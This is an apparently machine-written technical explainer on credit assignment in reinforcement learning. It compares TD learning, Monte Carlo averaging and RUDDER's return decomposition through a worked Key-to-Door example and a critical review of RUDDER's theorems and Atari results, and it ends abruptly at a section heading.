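# Credit assignment without Bellman backups: RUDDER, temporal value transport, synthetic returns and decision transformers compared

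## Delayed rewards and what Bellman backups do with them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action, but often most of the reward comes late. A chess program may get its single point for a win thirty moves after the exchange that decided the game, and the point doesn't show which moves mattered. Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and describes it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

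The standard tool is the Bellman backup, which updates the value of a state from its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Value therefore travels backwards through an episode one step at a time. This works well when consequences follow quickly, but badly when the delay is long or when rewards unrelated to the action arrive in between.

Several lines of work since 2018 try to avoid this difficulty. RUDDER trains a model to predict the total reward of an episode, then moves the reward to the steps that account for the prediction. Temporal value transport sends value directly back to moments the agent recalls from memory. Synthetic returns are learned estimates of how much being in one state adds to a later reward. Decision transformers learn no values and predict actions from recorded behavior and the total reward that followed it.

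### States, values and advantages

At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, the return is the sum of the rewards over that run, and the return-to-go is the sum from a given step onward. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. Standard theory assumes that the current state holds everything about the past that bears on the future (the Markov property). Agents that see only a camera image rarely meet this condition, so they need some form of memory.

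Most algorithms also discount: they multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The discounted return from step t is then

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it reduces noise by giving less weight to future rewards. But it also limits the agent's horizon. A reward shrinks to about 37% of its size after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and only 25 for γ = 0.96.

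The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is closer than the raw value to what people usually mean by credit. An action can have a high value merely because the agent is already in a good state. If any other action there would do as well, its advantage is zero.

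Advantages matter in practice because many agents learn by policy gradient, that is, by adjusting the parameters of the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. In its simplest undiscounted form the gradient is the expected value of

Σ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage, or less likely if the advantage is negative. A mistake in credit assignment goes directly into the policy.

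### One update, and the alternative

The return has a recursive structure: today's return is today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's return. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into a rule for learning from experience. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent sets

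V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

with a small step size α. Suppose V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.96 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.96 × 5 = 5.8, the error in brackets is 3.8, and V(s) rises to 2.38. The agent has learned something without waiting for the episode to end. But it has learned one guess from another (the technical word is bootstrapping), and if V(s′) was wrong, part of the mistake is now in V(s) as well.

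A Monte Carlo estimate avoids this by averaging the full returns observed after each episode ends, so earlier guesses can't bias it. But each return includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode, and a long episode contains a lot of it. An n-step return lies between the two extremes, adding up n observed rewards and then using an estimate for the rest.

### Key-to-Door

Most of the methods have been tested on Key-to-Door, a task introduced in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018). It has three phases. The agent starts in a room with a key and gets no reward for picking it up. It then spends a long stretch collecting apples, which give substantial reward. Finally, it reaches a door that opens and gives a reward only if the agent took the key. The reward from the apples is a distractor reward, meaning one that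 falls between an action and its consequence and is unrelated to either.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action starts to yield more total reward than the alternatives. For Key-to-Door, the paper gives this length as the whole episode, which runs from 90 to 530 steps depending on the version. It also relates the measure to TD, as the number of one-step updates needed before the agent can choose correctly.

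One version of the task is small enough to work through by hand and can be used for all four methods. The agent first takes the key or leaves it, with equal probability. It then spends one hundred steps collecting apples, for a total reward of either 0 or 10, each equally likely whether or not it has the key. Finally, the door gives a reward of 4 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. This gives four kinds of episode, each with probability one quarter.

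| Key | Apples | Door | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| taken | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, episodes with the key return 9 on average and episodes without it return 5. The value of the starting state is 7, so taking the key has an advantage of +2 and leaving it has an advantage of −2. Any method of credit assignment should find this difference of 4.

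The example deliberately leaves out the difficulty of exploration. In the full task, an untrained agent may hardly ever pick up the key, and then it has nothing to learn from. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that reaching the first success is a problem of exploration, and that credit assignment begins once the data include successful episodes. Here half of all episodes include the key, so if the agent fails to learn the key's value, the cause can only be credit assignment.

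### What TD makes of the example

Hung and colleagues use γ = 0.96 for several of their agents. The door is 100 steps from the key, and 0.96 to the power of 100 is about 0.017, so the door's 4 points are worth about 0.07 when the agent decides about the key. Ten steps before the door, they are still worth 2.7. Discounting in effect assigns credit by recency, so the key, the one thing that mattered, gets almost none. In related tasks, Hung and colleagues use a 30-second apple phase at 15 steps per second. That is 450 steps, over which discounting leaves about one hundred-millionth of the reward.

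Setting γ to 1 removes the shrinkage, but the reward still has to propagate back through the states. Suppose the agent keeps a table with one value per state, starts all values at zero and updates them in the order in which it visits the states. After the first episode with the key, only the value of the state at the door has gained from the door's reward. After the second, the value of the state before it has gained a little too. The value of the choice at the start first gains from the reward in the 101st such episode, and the gain is minute because each step back multiplies it by α. With α = 0.1, it takes about 1,000 episodes with the key, or about 2,000 in all, for the door's contribution at the start to reach half its final size. If the step size shrinks over time, as it does in a running average, this takes far longer, and *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves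 that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias then grows exponentially with the delay.

All of this assumes that the states in the apple phase include whether the agent holds the key. If they show only apples, each state has a single value, averaged over episodes with and without the key. Taking the key and leaving it then lead to the same next-state value, so one-step TD cannot distinguish them however long it runs.

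A large neural network trained on plenty of data can still struggle with long delays, as a table does. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their cleanest experiment uses a combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a standard one-step deep TD learner with one that used 64-step returns, on data that covered the whole lock and with no discounting. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both learners satisfied their own update rules about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end because small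 mistakes accumulated along the chain. A bigger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

In the same paper, Park and colleagues report a similar pattern on simulated robot tasks with up to one billion recorded transitions. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all four tasks, and models of up to 591 million parameters did not change that. Replacing one-step returns with n-step returns, with everything else the same, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Neither the lock nor the robot tasks contain distractor rewards, so these results are evidence only about the length of the chain. This evidence is persuasive because the lock separates the length of the chain from missing data and poor exploration.

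Longer returns have since become a common remedy, although *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still describes value learning from recorded data as typically TD-based and often subject to accumulating bias. However, according to *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data. In the running example, a window of 50 steps can contain the key or the door but never both, so if the apple phase shows no sign of the key, no number of such windows will connect them.

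### What Monte Carlo makes of it

Averaging full returns removes the chain. The door's 4 points count in full toward the key from the first episode, whether or not the apple states record the key. But the apples still add 0 or 10 to every return, which is noise with a standard deviation of 5 around a gap of 4. If we compare one episode with the key to one without, the episode without the key has the higher return a quarter of the time, because it returns 10 with apples while the episode with the key returns only 4 without them.

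After n episodes, half of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10/√n. At n = 25 it is 2, so the gap is twice its standard error, a usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Twenty-five episodes is not many, but the number needed grows with the square of the noise, so it would rise to 100 if each apple gave a reward of 0 or 20. A real agent also has to settle hundreds of decisions, most of them about apples, from the same noisy totals.

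Discounting reduces the noise here, but it reduces the signal far more. If the apple rewards are spread evenly over the 100 steps, γ = 0.96 reduces their noise about fourfold and the door's reward about sixtyfold, so the learner needs roughly 5,000 episodes instead of 25.

Experiments on the full Key-to-Door task agree with this arithmetic. Hung and colleagues trained recurrent agents without discounting and varied only how much the apple reward fluctuated. The agents learned to fetch the key when the reward fluctuated little, but did steadily worse as the fluctuation grew. This fits Hung and colleagues' calculation that a noisy distractor phase obscures the learning signal in proportion to the variance of its reward. The delay was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the failures by itself. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) describes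 a more general problem, which is that the classic approach has no way to "skip over" unrelated events between an action and its reward.

### Two senses of "without Bellman backups"

The alternatives skip over those events in different ways, and some still use backups. RUDDER, temporal value transport and synthetic returns assign credit without a chain of backups and build it into the reward. A more or less ordinary agent, usually one that uses TD, then learns its policy from the altered reward. In the example, such a method might give the agent 4 points when it takes the key, which would cut the delay that TD has to bridge from 100 steps to none.

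The methods differ in how much they still rely on Bellman backups. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use RUDDER's redistributed reward with policy gradient methods or with Q-learning, a form of TD that learns action values. They also describe an ideal case in which expected future reward is zero, so the agent can estimate an action's value by averaging its immediate reward, without a backup. Agents with temporal value transport still bootstrap from the next step, and the quantity they send back to an earlier moment is itself a learned value. Raposo and colleagues choose to keep TD. They argue that recency is often a good guide to credit, so TD can handle short delays while the synthetic return handles long ones.

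Decision transformers avoid backups in a stricter sense. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on recorded episodes to predict each action from the states, the earlier actions and the return-to-go. The agent fits no value function and needs no discount factor. Because it does not bootstrap, value does not have to pass back through the episode step by step. To act, the agent takes a return requested by the user and produces the actions that tended to go with such a return in the data. The apples' rewards still interfere, because the return-to-go at the key adds them to the door's reward, and a request for 10 points matches an episode in which the agent left the key behind.

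## RUDDER: moving the reward to the step that earned it

Without discounting, the timing of a reward within an episode doesn't affect the return. In the running example, the agent could get the door's 4 points when it takes the key, and every episode would still have the same total. RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards") uses this freedom to move the reward to the steps where its prediction of the return changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed a theory of why moving the reward does no harm and where it has to go to be most useful.

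### Why moving the reward does no harm

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. Redistributed rewards often depend on earlier steps too. Suppose the reward measures how much the agent's position has improved. The reward for reaching a given position is then positive if the agent came from a worse one and negative if it came from a better one, although the current state and action are the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best redistribution is in general impossible if the reward has to be Markov, so they use sequence-Markov decision processes, in which states still obey the Markov rule but the reward may depend on earlier parts of the episode.

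Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if each sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both. Redistribution meets the strict condition because it moves reward within a sequence without changing the total.

It follows that the original and redistributed tasks have the same optimal policies, which is the first main result (Theorem 1). A policy's expected return is the average return over sequences, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. Moving the reward changes neither the weights nor the returns, so every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policies remain optimal.

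The theorem covers every redistribution that preserves the total return, including useless ones such as giving the whole return at the last step or splitting it evenly over all steps. It therefore guarantees that a poor redistribution won't make the agent learn the wrong goal, but not that the agent will learn any faster.

### Where the reward should go

Let κ be the expected sum of all redistributed rewards after the current one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if κ is zero after every state and action. The value of an action is then its expected immediate reward.

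Theorem 2 describes what such a redistribution looks like. It holds for one fixed policy and assumes that the original task pays all its reward at the end of the episode. Let Q be the action values in that original task, and let r̂(t) be the redistributed reward at step t, which may depend only on the current and the previous state and action. The redistribution is optimal exactly when

E[ r̂(t) ] = Q(s(t), a(t)) − Q(s(t−1), a(t−1))

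where the expectation takes both state-action pairs as given. The first step has no predecessor and earns Q(s(0), a(0)) in full. Each later step earns the amount by which it changes the expected return.

These differences leave no further reward to expect because, when no reward arrives along the way, Q at one step is the average of Q at the next. The expected change is therefore zero, and so is the expected sum of all later changes. Conversely, if the agent expects no further reward, the rewards so far must already add up to the expected return, so each new reward must be the difference between two successive expectations.

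With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the right-hand side is the TD error for action values. RUDDER obtains it from a model of complete returns, while TD has to build up the values through a chain of backups.

If the task's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step receives a reward equal to the change in the probability of success. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same rule to the reasoning of language models, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

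In the running example, the apples give rewards along the way, so we first have to move those rewards to the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that this also preserves the optimal policies, provided that the state keeps a record of the reward so far. Taking the key then has a value of 9, and leaving it has a value of 5. The apple phase raises or lowers the expected return by 5, depending on whether there are apples. The door doesn't change the expected return, because the outcome is certain by then.

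| Key | Apples | Reward at the key step | Reward in the apple phase | Reward at the door | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 10 | 9 | +5 | 0 | 14 |
| taken | 0 | 9 | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| left | 10 | 5 | +5 | 0 | 10 |
| left | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to the original return, and the apple phase averages zero whatever the agent did with the key.

By Theorem 3, an action's expected immediate reward under an optimal redistribution equals its original value minus an amount that depends only on the state. Since that amount is the same for every action in the state, it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the advantages are those of the original task. At the start of the example, the rewards of 9 and 5 average 7, which gives advantages of +2 and −2, as before. The agent can learn these expected rewards by averaging the immediate rewards it receives. This makes the task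 a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent picks the action with the highest average immediate reward in each state and ignores what comes later.

With the rewards in the table, one episode of each kind would be enough to decide whether to take the key, whereas averaging full returns took about 25 episodes. But this comparison treats the 9 and the 5 as known, and a real agent has to learn them from the same noisy returns. RUDDER therefore helps only if its network can learn them more efficiently than plain averaging.

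### What delay costs TD and Monte Carlo

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove a theorem about each of the two standard learners. The TD theorem generalizes the slow start of the table learner in the running example. If all values start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the value i steps before the end first changes by the reward times α to the power i + 1. Eligibility traces extend TD by updating many earlier steps at once, so the reward affects those steps immediately, but the weight k steps back is (γλ) to the power k, where λ is a setting below 1. With γ = 1 and the common choice λ = 0.9, the weight 100 steps back is about 0.00003.

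RUDDER concludes that TD needs exponentially many updates, but this theorem covers only the size of the first update. Later updates are larger, and along a fixed chain of states with a constant step size, the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the delay. The exponential result for shrinking step sizes comes from earlier work that the paper cites.

A random reward or transition late in an episode adds variance to the Monte Carlo estimates at earlier steps, and without discounting this noise doesn't fade on the way back. The Monte Carlo theorem gives the number of states the noise reaches, assuming that each state records the time and that the links between successive steps are random. If a state has c possible predecessors on average, this number at first grows like c to the power of the delay, then only linearly once the noise has reached nearly all states. The exponential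 growth is in the number of noisy estimates, and the variance of any single estimate need not grow that way. In a grid world with a fixed policy and delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of state-action pairs with a variance above a set threshold grew exponentially.

### Discount factors below 1

The guarantees assume γ = 1 and episodes that end. With a lower discount factor, a reward is worth more if it comes earlier, so moving it can change which policy is best. Suppose leaving the key earned 1 point immediately. With γ = 0.96, the door's 4 points are worth about 0.07 at the start, so the best discounted policy leaves the key. If the algorithm moves all 4 points to the key step, the best policy takes the key. Many designers would prefer that result, but it isn't optimal for the original discounted task.

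The guarantee still holds if the redistribution keeps the discounted sum of rewards. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), an applied paper on electricity grids, proves this for a method that divides each episode into non-overlapping segments and requires the new rewards in each segment to have the same discounted sum as the old ones. Every episode then keeps its discounted return, so every policy keeps its value and the optimal policies stay the same. But discounting shrinks the door's 4 points to 0.07 when they are moved back to the key. Although TD no longer has to propagate that reward through a hundred states, it is still tiny next to the apples. Credit also can't move from one segment to another.

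Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect their approach to extend to discounted tasks that never end, but it could then no longer begin by moving all the reward to the end of the episode. They studied the undiscounted case because discounting makes delayed rewards matter less and so hides much of the problem.

### Predicting the return at every step

The network in RUDDER is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps information in memory cells. At every step it outputs a prediction g(t) of the return of the whole episode, including the part that has already happened. The redistributed reward is the change in this prediction:

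r̂(t) = g(t) − g(t−1)

with g set to zero before the first step. Added up over an episode, these differences leave only the last prediction. If the last prediction is wrong, a final correction pays the actual return minus that prediction. A network that ends a 14-point episode with a prediction of 13 leaves a correction of 1. This keeps the total, and with it the guarantee that the optimal policies don't change. The correction also absorbs any randomness in the final reward that no network could have predicted. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread it evenly over all steps.

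RUDDER's arithmetic is close to that of reward shaping, an older technique that adds to each reward the change in a potential, a number attached to each state. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains agents on conversations with a reward only at the end, treats the two as one method. Its potential starts and ends at zero, so the last turn receives the outcome minus the credit already given to earlier turns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues regard shaping as a special case of redistribution, but stress that ordinary shaping adds rewards without removing the delayed one, so TD still has to carry that reward back. In RUDDER, almost no reward remains at the end when the prediction is good.

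RUDDER also considers two other ways to split a prediction, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a network's output back to its inputs. Both use information from later in the episode to score an earlier step, which adds variance, so RUDDER favors differences between consecutive predictions. Differences also cancel some errors. If the network expects 3 points too many from the apples both before and after the agent takes the key, the reward for the key is still right.

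This cancellation works better with an LSTM than with a network that has no memory. A memoryless network has to predict the return from each state separately, so its errors vary from step to step, and each change in the error becomes a false reward. An LSTM's predictions change mainly when it stores something new.

Such a network can beat plain averaging, even though it learns from the same returns, because it also learns from predictions made late in the episode. Early on, it can't predict much better than an average would. Just after the agent takes the key, for example, the return may still be 14 or 4. By the end of the episode that uncertainty is gone, and a network that remembers the key and counts the apples can predict the return exactly, as the apple total plus 4 for the key. Errors in the late predictions therefore train the network to remember the key, and once it does, its prediction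 also jumps at the key step.

Suppose the network has learned only to keep this count and can't yet forecast apples. The redistributed reward would then be 4 or 0 at the key step, 10 or 0 during the apple phase, and 0 at the door. This isn't an optimal redistribution, because after the key step an average of 5 points from apples is still to come. But that average is the same for both actions, and the difference of 4 between them already appears at the key step.

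Arjona-Medina and colleagues report seeing this in practice. On one of their artificial tasks, RUDDER had already found the right policy while the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to use as a value function. They had begun the project by trying to use an LSTM as a value function, which failed. They give no figures for either observation.

### Explaining away

Markov states are one obstacle, because everything that matters for the reward is still visible in the last state. If the agent holds the key, a "key bit" in the state stays on all the way to the door. The network can then predict the return from the last state alone, without storing when the bit came on. Its prediction jumps at the door, so the reward stays there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the term "explaining away" for cases like this, where a later state that records an event gets the credit that should have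 gone to the event.

RUDDER feeds the network the difference between each state-action pair and the one before. In these differences, the bit that records whether the agent has the key is zero except at the step where the agent takes it. To predict the return, the network must store that event when it happens, so its prediction changes at that step. This argument depends on the differences being statistically independent, so that later ones carry no information about earlier ones. That is a strong assumption, because if an agent with the key walks straight to the door while an agent without it wanders about, the agent's later movements show whether it has the key.

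In their experiments on Atari video games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the pixel difference between two frames and the full current frame at each step. The full frame brings back the information that the differences were meant to hide. To counteract this, they trained the network to predict its own output ten steps later as well as the return, which encourages it to store events early. This did not always work, and they blame explaining away for RUDDER's poor result in the basketball game Double Dunk.

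### Finding episodes to learn from

If every episode has the same return, the network has no differences in return to attribute to particular steps. RUDDER uses two mechanisms to find and keep episodes with different returns, but neither is part of the theory.

The lessons buffer stores instructive episodes so that the LSTM can train on them repeatedly. In the Atari version, it holds up to 128 stretches of play. Their ranking gives equal weight to how badly the LSTM predicted their return and how far that return is from the average. A new stretch replaces the lowest-ranked one if it ranks higher. The LSTM trains more often on stretches with large prediction errors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest that the buffer could also hold human demonstrations, as an alternative to exploration.

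Safe exploration makes long and unusual episodes more likely. For a random period in the middle of a game, the agent picks at random among all the actions that its policy scores above a threshold. This lets it try new actions while avoiding those with very low scores, which often end the game early. In the Atari experiments, two of the eight copies of the agent explored this way, and only the LSTM trained on the resulting steps.

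*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses similar safeguards in its own version of RUDDER, built for a task in which an agent repairs and transports goods. The network is small, with 16 hidden units and 8 input numbers per step. It starts training only after the buffer holds more than 256 episodes and the agent has seen at least two different returns.

### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose the weakness of one kind of competing method. They ran 100 trials per method and counted how many episodes each method needed to solve the task. The standard learners were Monte Carlo and Q(λ), which is Q-learning with eligibility traces. The policy could use a table with one value per state and action. RUDDER ran without the lessons buffer or safe exploration.

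In the first task, a bomb will explode at the end of the episode. The agent can run away, which earns a small reward at each step, or go to the bomb and defuse it, which incurs a small penalty at each step but earns a large reward half of the time. Defusing is only slightly better on average, so the agent needs accurate value estimates. RUDDER learned significantly faster than Q(λ), Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo tree search (a planning method that simulates many possible futures) at every delay tested.

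The second task, The Choice, resembles the running example. Only the first action matters. It earns a fixed bonus at the end, but the final reward also includes a large random part that depends on which states the agent happens to pass through and averages out to zero. The table below gives the mean number of episodes to a solution. (The appendix discusses these figures under The Choice, although their caption names the grid world.)

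| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, while Monte Carlo's grows roughly in proportion to it. Learning time varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2,344 episodes for RUDDER at a delay of 10.

The third task, Trace-Back, compares RUDDER with reward shaping. The agent moves on a grid, and only its first two moves matter. With the right pair, it loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end of the episode. With any other pair, it earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The shaping methods used potentials derived from RUDDER's redistributed rewards and predictions, so they had much the same information. SARSA(λ) is another form of TD with eligibility traces.

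| Delay | RUDDER | Best shaping method | Q(λ) | SARSA(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 996 | 4,036 | 14,720 | 8,682 |
| 10 | 1,186 | 10,982 | 44,017 | 48,158 |
| 20 | 1,159 | 35,852 | 186,874 | 273,061 |

At a delay of 20, RUDDER was about 30 times faster than the best shaping method and about 160 times faster than Q(λ). Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo out of the Trace-Back comparison. It doesn't pass information back through the states, and they note that it would solve this task very quickly. The results therefore show an advantage over methods that carry reward back step by step, and The Choice is the better task for comparing RUDDER with Monte Carlo.

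The figures for these two tasks don't support the paper's description of RUDDER as exponentially faster than TD as the delay grows. If the learning time of Q(λ) grew exponentially, each additional 10 steps of delay would multiply it by the same factor. In The Choice, the first 10 additional steps multiply the learning time by 2.6 and the next 10 by only 1.8. In Trace-Back, doubling the delay from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples it, which is consistent with quadratic growth. RUDDER's advantage is still very large, but the episode counts don't include the extra work of training an LSTM as well as a policy.

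### Atari games

The larger test compared RUDDER on 52 Atari games with a baseline of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method that also learns a value function. PPO agents for Atari usually receive only the sign of each reward, so a large delayed reward would count no more than a small immediate one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead scaled rewards by the highest return so far. They also added safe exploration and an automatic control on how random the policy was. RUDDER ran on top of the same modified PPO with the same settings, so the comparison is fair, but the baseline scores aren't those of standard PPO.

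Each agent trained on 200 million frames with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher average score over all of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 32 games, and the baseline did in 20. Over the last ten games played in training, RUDDER scored higher in 29 and the baseline in 21, with ties in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. These margins are modest, since coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

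The case for RUDDER depends more on the games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose four in which the main difficulty is the delay rather than hard exploration.

| Game | Average over training: PPO | Average over training: with RUDDER | Final score: PPO | Final score: with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 61.5 | 179 | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 1,393 | 1,918 | 616 | 1,827 |
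| Venture | 738 | 885 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,105 | 2,462 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

The final scores roughly triple in Bowling, Solaris and Seaquest and rise by about two thirds in Venture. Part of the gap in Solaris arises because the baseline got worse during training, and the average scores differ much less. The clearest case is Bowling, where a turn lasts more than 200 frames and gives a reward only at the end. RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure, and in Seaquest for surfacing to refill the submarine's oxygen. A player would also pick out these steps as important, which suggests that the gains come from better credit assignment and not from a side effect of the extra network.

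RUDDER's results were more mixed across all 52 games. It also scored far above the baseline in some shooting games outside the chosen four, such as Phoenix (190,123 against 46,758), but its final scores were much lower in Gopher (23,367 against 102,916) and Hero (15,068 against 32,383). With only three seeds, some of these differences may be chance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues investigated several failures and traced most of them to the LSTM, which learned too slowly in Breakout, produced spurious rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels in Qbert. In Montezuma's Revenge, both agents scored zero because neither found the reward.

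RUDDER can introduce spurious rewards. In principle, the final correction at the end of the episode cancels any reward the network gave by mistake, but the agent then has to connect the correction with the mistake across the kind of delay RUDDER was meant to remove. When the original rewards are prompt, RUDDER has little benefit to offset this risk, and training the LSTM takes extra time. The paper lists spurious rewards, the extra training time when rewards are prompt, and very long sequences as limitations.

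### Long games and shortcuts

An Atari game can last many thousands of steps, too many for the LSTM to process in one piece. The Atari version therefore splits play into chunks of about 500 steps (512 in the implementation) and treats each chunk as a separate episode, so reward can't move between chunks. Within a chunk, training passes errors back through at most 128 steps, so an error in the prediction at the door can't directly train the network to record that the agent picked up a key 200 steps earlier.

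At the end of an unfinished chunk, the return is still unknown, so the algorithm uses the expected future reward from PPO's value function, which is a bootstrapped estimate. The version of RUDDER that played Atari therefore uses Bellman backups both to train its policy and to set the target for the network that replaces them.

It also assigns redistributed rewards during a game, before the final correction is known. In place of the correction, it measures the network's quality by its error at the end of a chunk. Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 once the error reaches a fifth of the possible maximum. The agent then computes one set of advantages from the original rewards and another from the redistributed ones, and weights the second set by the quality. This sensibly limits the influence of a bad network. But strict return equivalence no longer holds exactly, so the proof that the optimal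 policies stay the same doesn't strictly cover the agent that produced the Atari scores.

### A moving target

A redistribution is optimal for only one policy, because it is based on action values, which depend on how the agent will behave later. Suppose the door in the running example opens only if the agent pushes it, and an untrained agent with the key pushes half of the time. Taking the key is then worth 7 and leaving it is worth 5. Once the agent has learned to push every time, taking the key is worth 9. Until the LSTM learns this new value, the agent still gets 7 for taking the key and another 2 for pushing, so half of the key's benefit is again delayed by 100 steps.

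The old redistribution still preserves each episode's total reward, so the best policy does not change, but learning slows down. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose estimating the leftover future reward κ with TD and moving it to earlier steps as well. This reintroduces the Bellman backup, but only for the part of the reward that the LSTM missed.

Because the policy and the network both change during training, it isn't obvious that learning converges. Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020) showed in *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* that it does under certain conditions. They treat RUDDER as two linked regressions. One network fits the returns of episodes and so determines the redistributed rewards, and the other fits action values to those rewards. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the one for the action values shrinks faster, so the return network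 can adapt almost fully to the current policy before the policy changes much.

Under these conditions, both networks converge to a local minimum of their errors. The proof allows deep networks of any size, whereas earlier proofs for this family of methods needed linear ones. It assumes γ = 1, a finite number of states that record the time, smooth functions with bounded parameters, and error surfaces whose minima are isolated. Holzleitner and colleagues admit that their argument for why learning stays near its starting region is partly heuristic. They also do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal, because a local minimum may correspond to a poor policy.

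Their version of RUDDER is simpler than the one used for Atari. It trains the return network on episodes from the current policy, and the return and policy networks share no weights. The Atari agent trained its return network, an LSTM, on a buffer of selected older episodes and gave it visual features from the policy network. Those features kept changing as the policy learned.

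## Return decomposition after RUDDER

RUDDER needs a recurrent network that reads whole episodes, a buffer of instructive episodes and a correction for the network's mistakes. Most of its successors drop some or all of these components. They typically learn a reward for each state-action pair, ignoring what came earlier in the episode, and train an ordinary TD agent on these rewards.

This simplification changes the goal. RUDDER is designed to make the expected future reward zero, so it moves the credit for the key to the moment the agent takes it. A method that looks for step rewards that sum to the return may just recover the task's original rewards. This helps a lot when an experimenter hides frequent rewards and reveals only their total, but it doesn't help in Key-to-Door, where the original reward for the key comes at the door.

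### An equal share for every step

The simplest successor trains no additional network. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, replace the reward of each state-action pair with an average:

r̂(s, a) = average of R(τ) over the past episodes τ that contain (s, a)

Iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR) rescales the return R(τ) of each episode τ to lie between 0 and 1. In effect, it gives every step of an episode an equal share of the return, then averages the shares that a given state and action receive across episodes. It assumes only that good steps turn up more often in episodes with high returns.

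The running example has 102 steps: one for the key, one hundred for the apples and one for the door. If each step gets 1/102 of the return, taking the key earns 9/102 on average and leaving it earns 5/102. If the apple states show whether the agent has the key, every later step repeats this difference of 4/102, and the differences over all 102 steps add up to 4, the key's full benefit. Spreading out the credit already helps a discounting agent. With γ = 0.96, the key's benefit is worth about 1 point at the start, compared with 0.07 when it all arrived at the door.

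If the apple states don't show the key, only the first and last steps differ. The key's total benefit falls to 8/102, or less than 0.1, while the apples are still worth almost 10. IRCR doesn't preserve each episode's return, so RUDDER's guarantee about optimal policies doesn't cover it. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that the new rewards could lead to unintended behavior. For example, if the agent's past episodes all come from one region of the task, the averages may keep it there.

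### Many rewards fit the same returns

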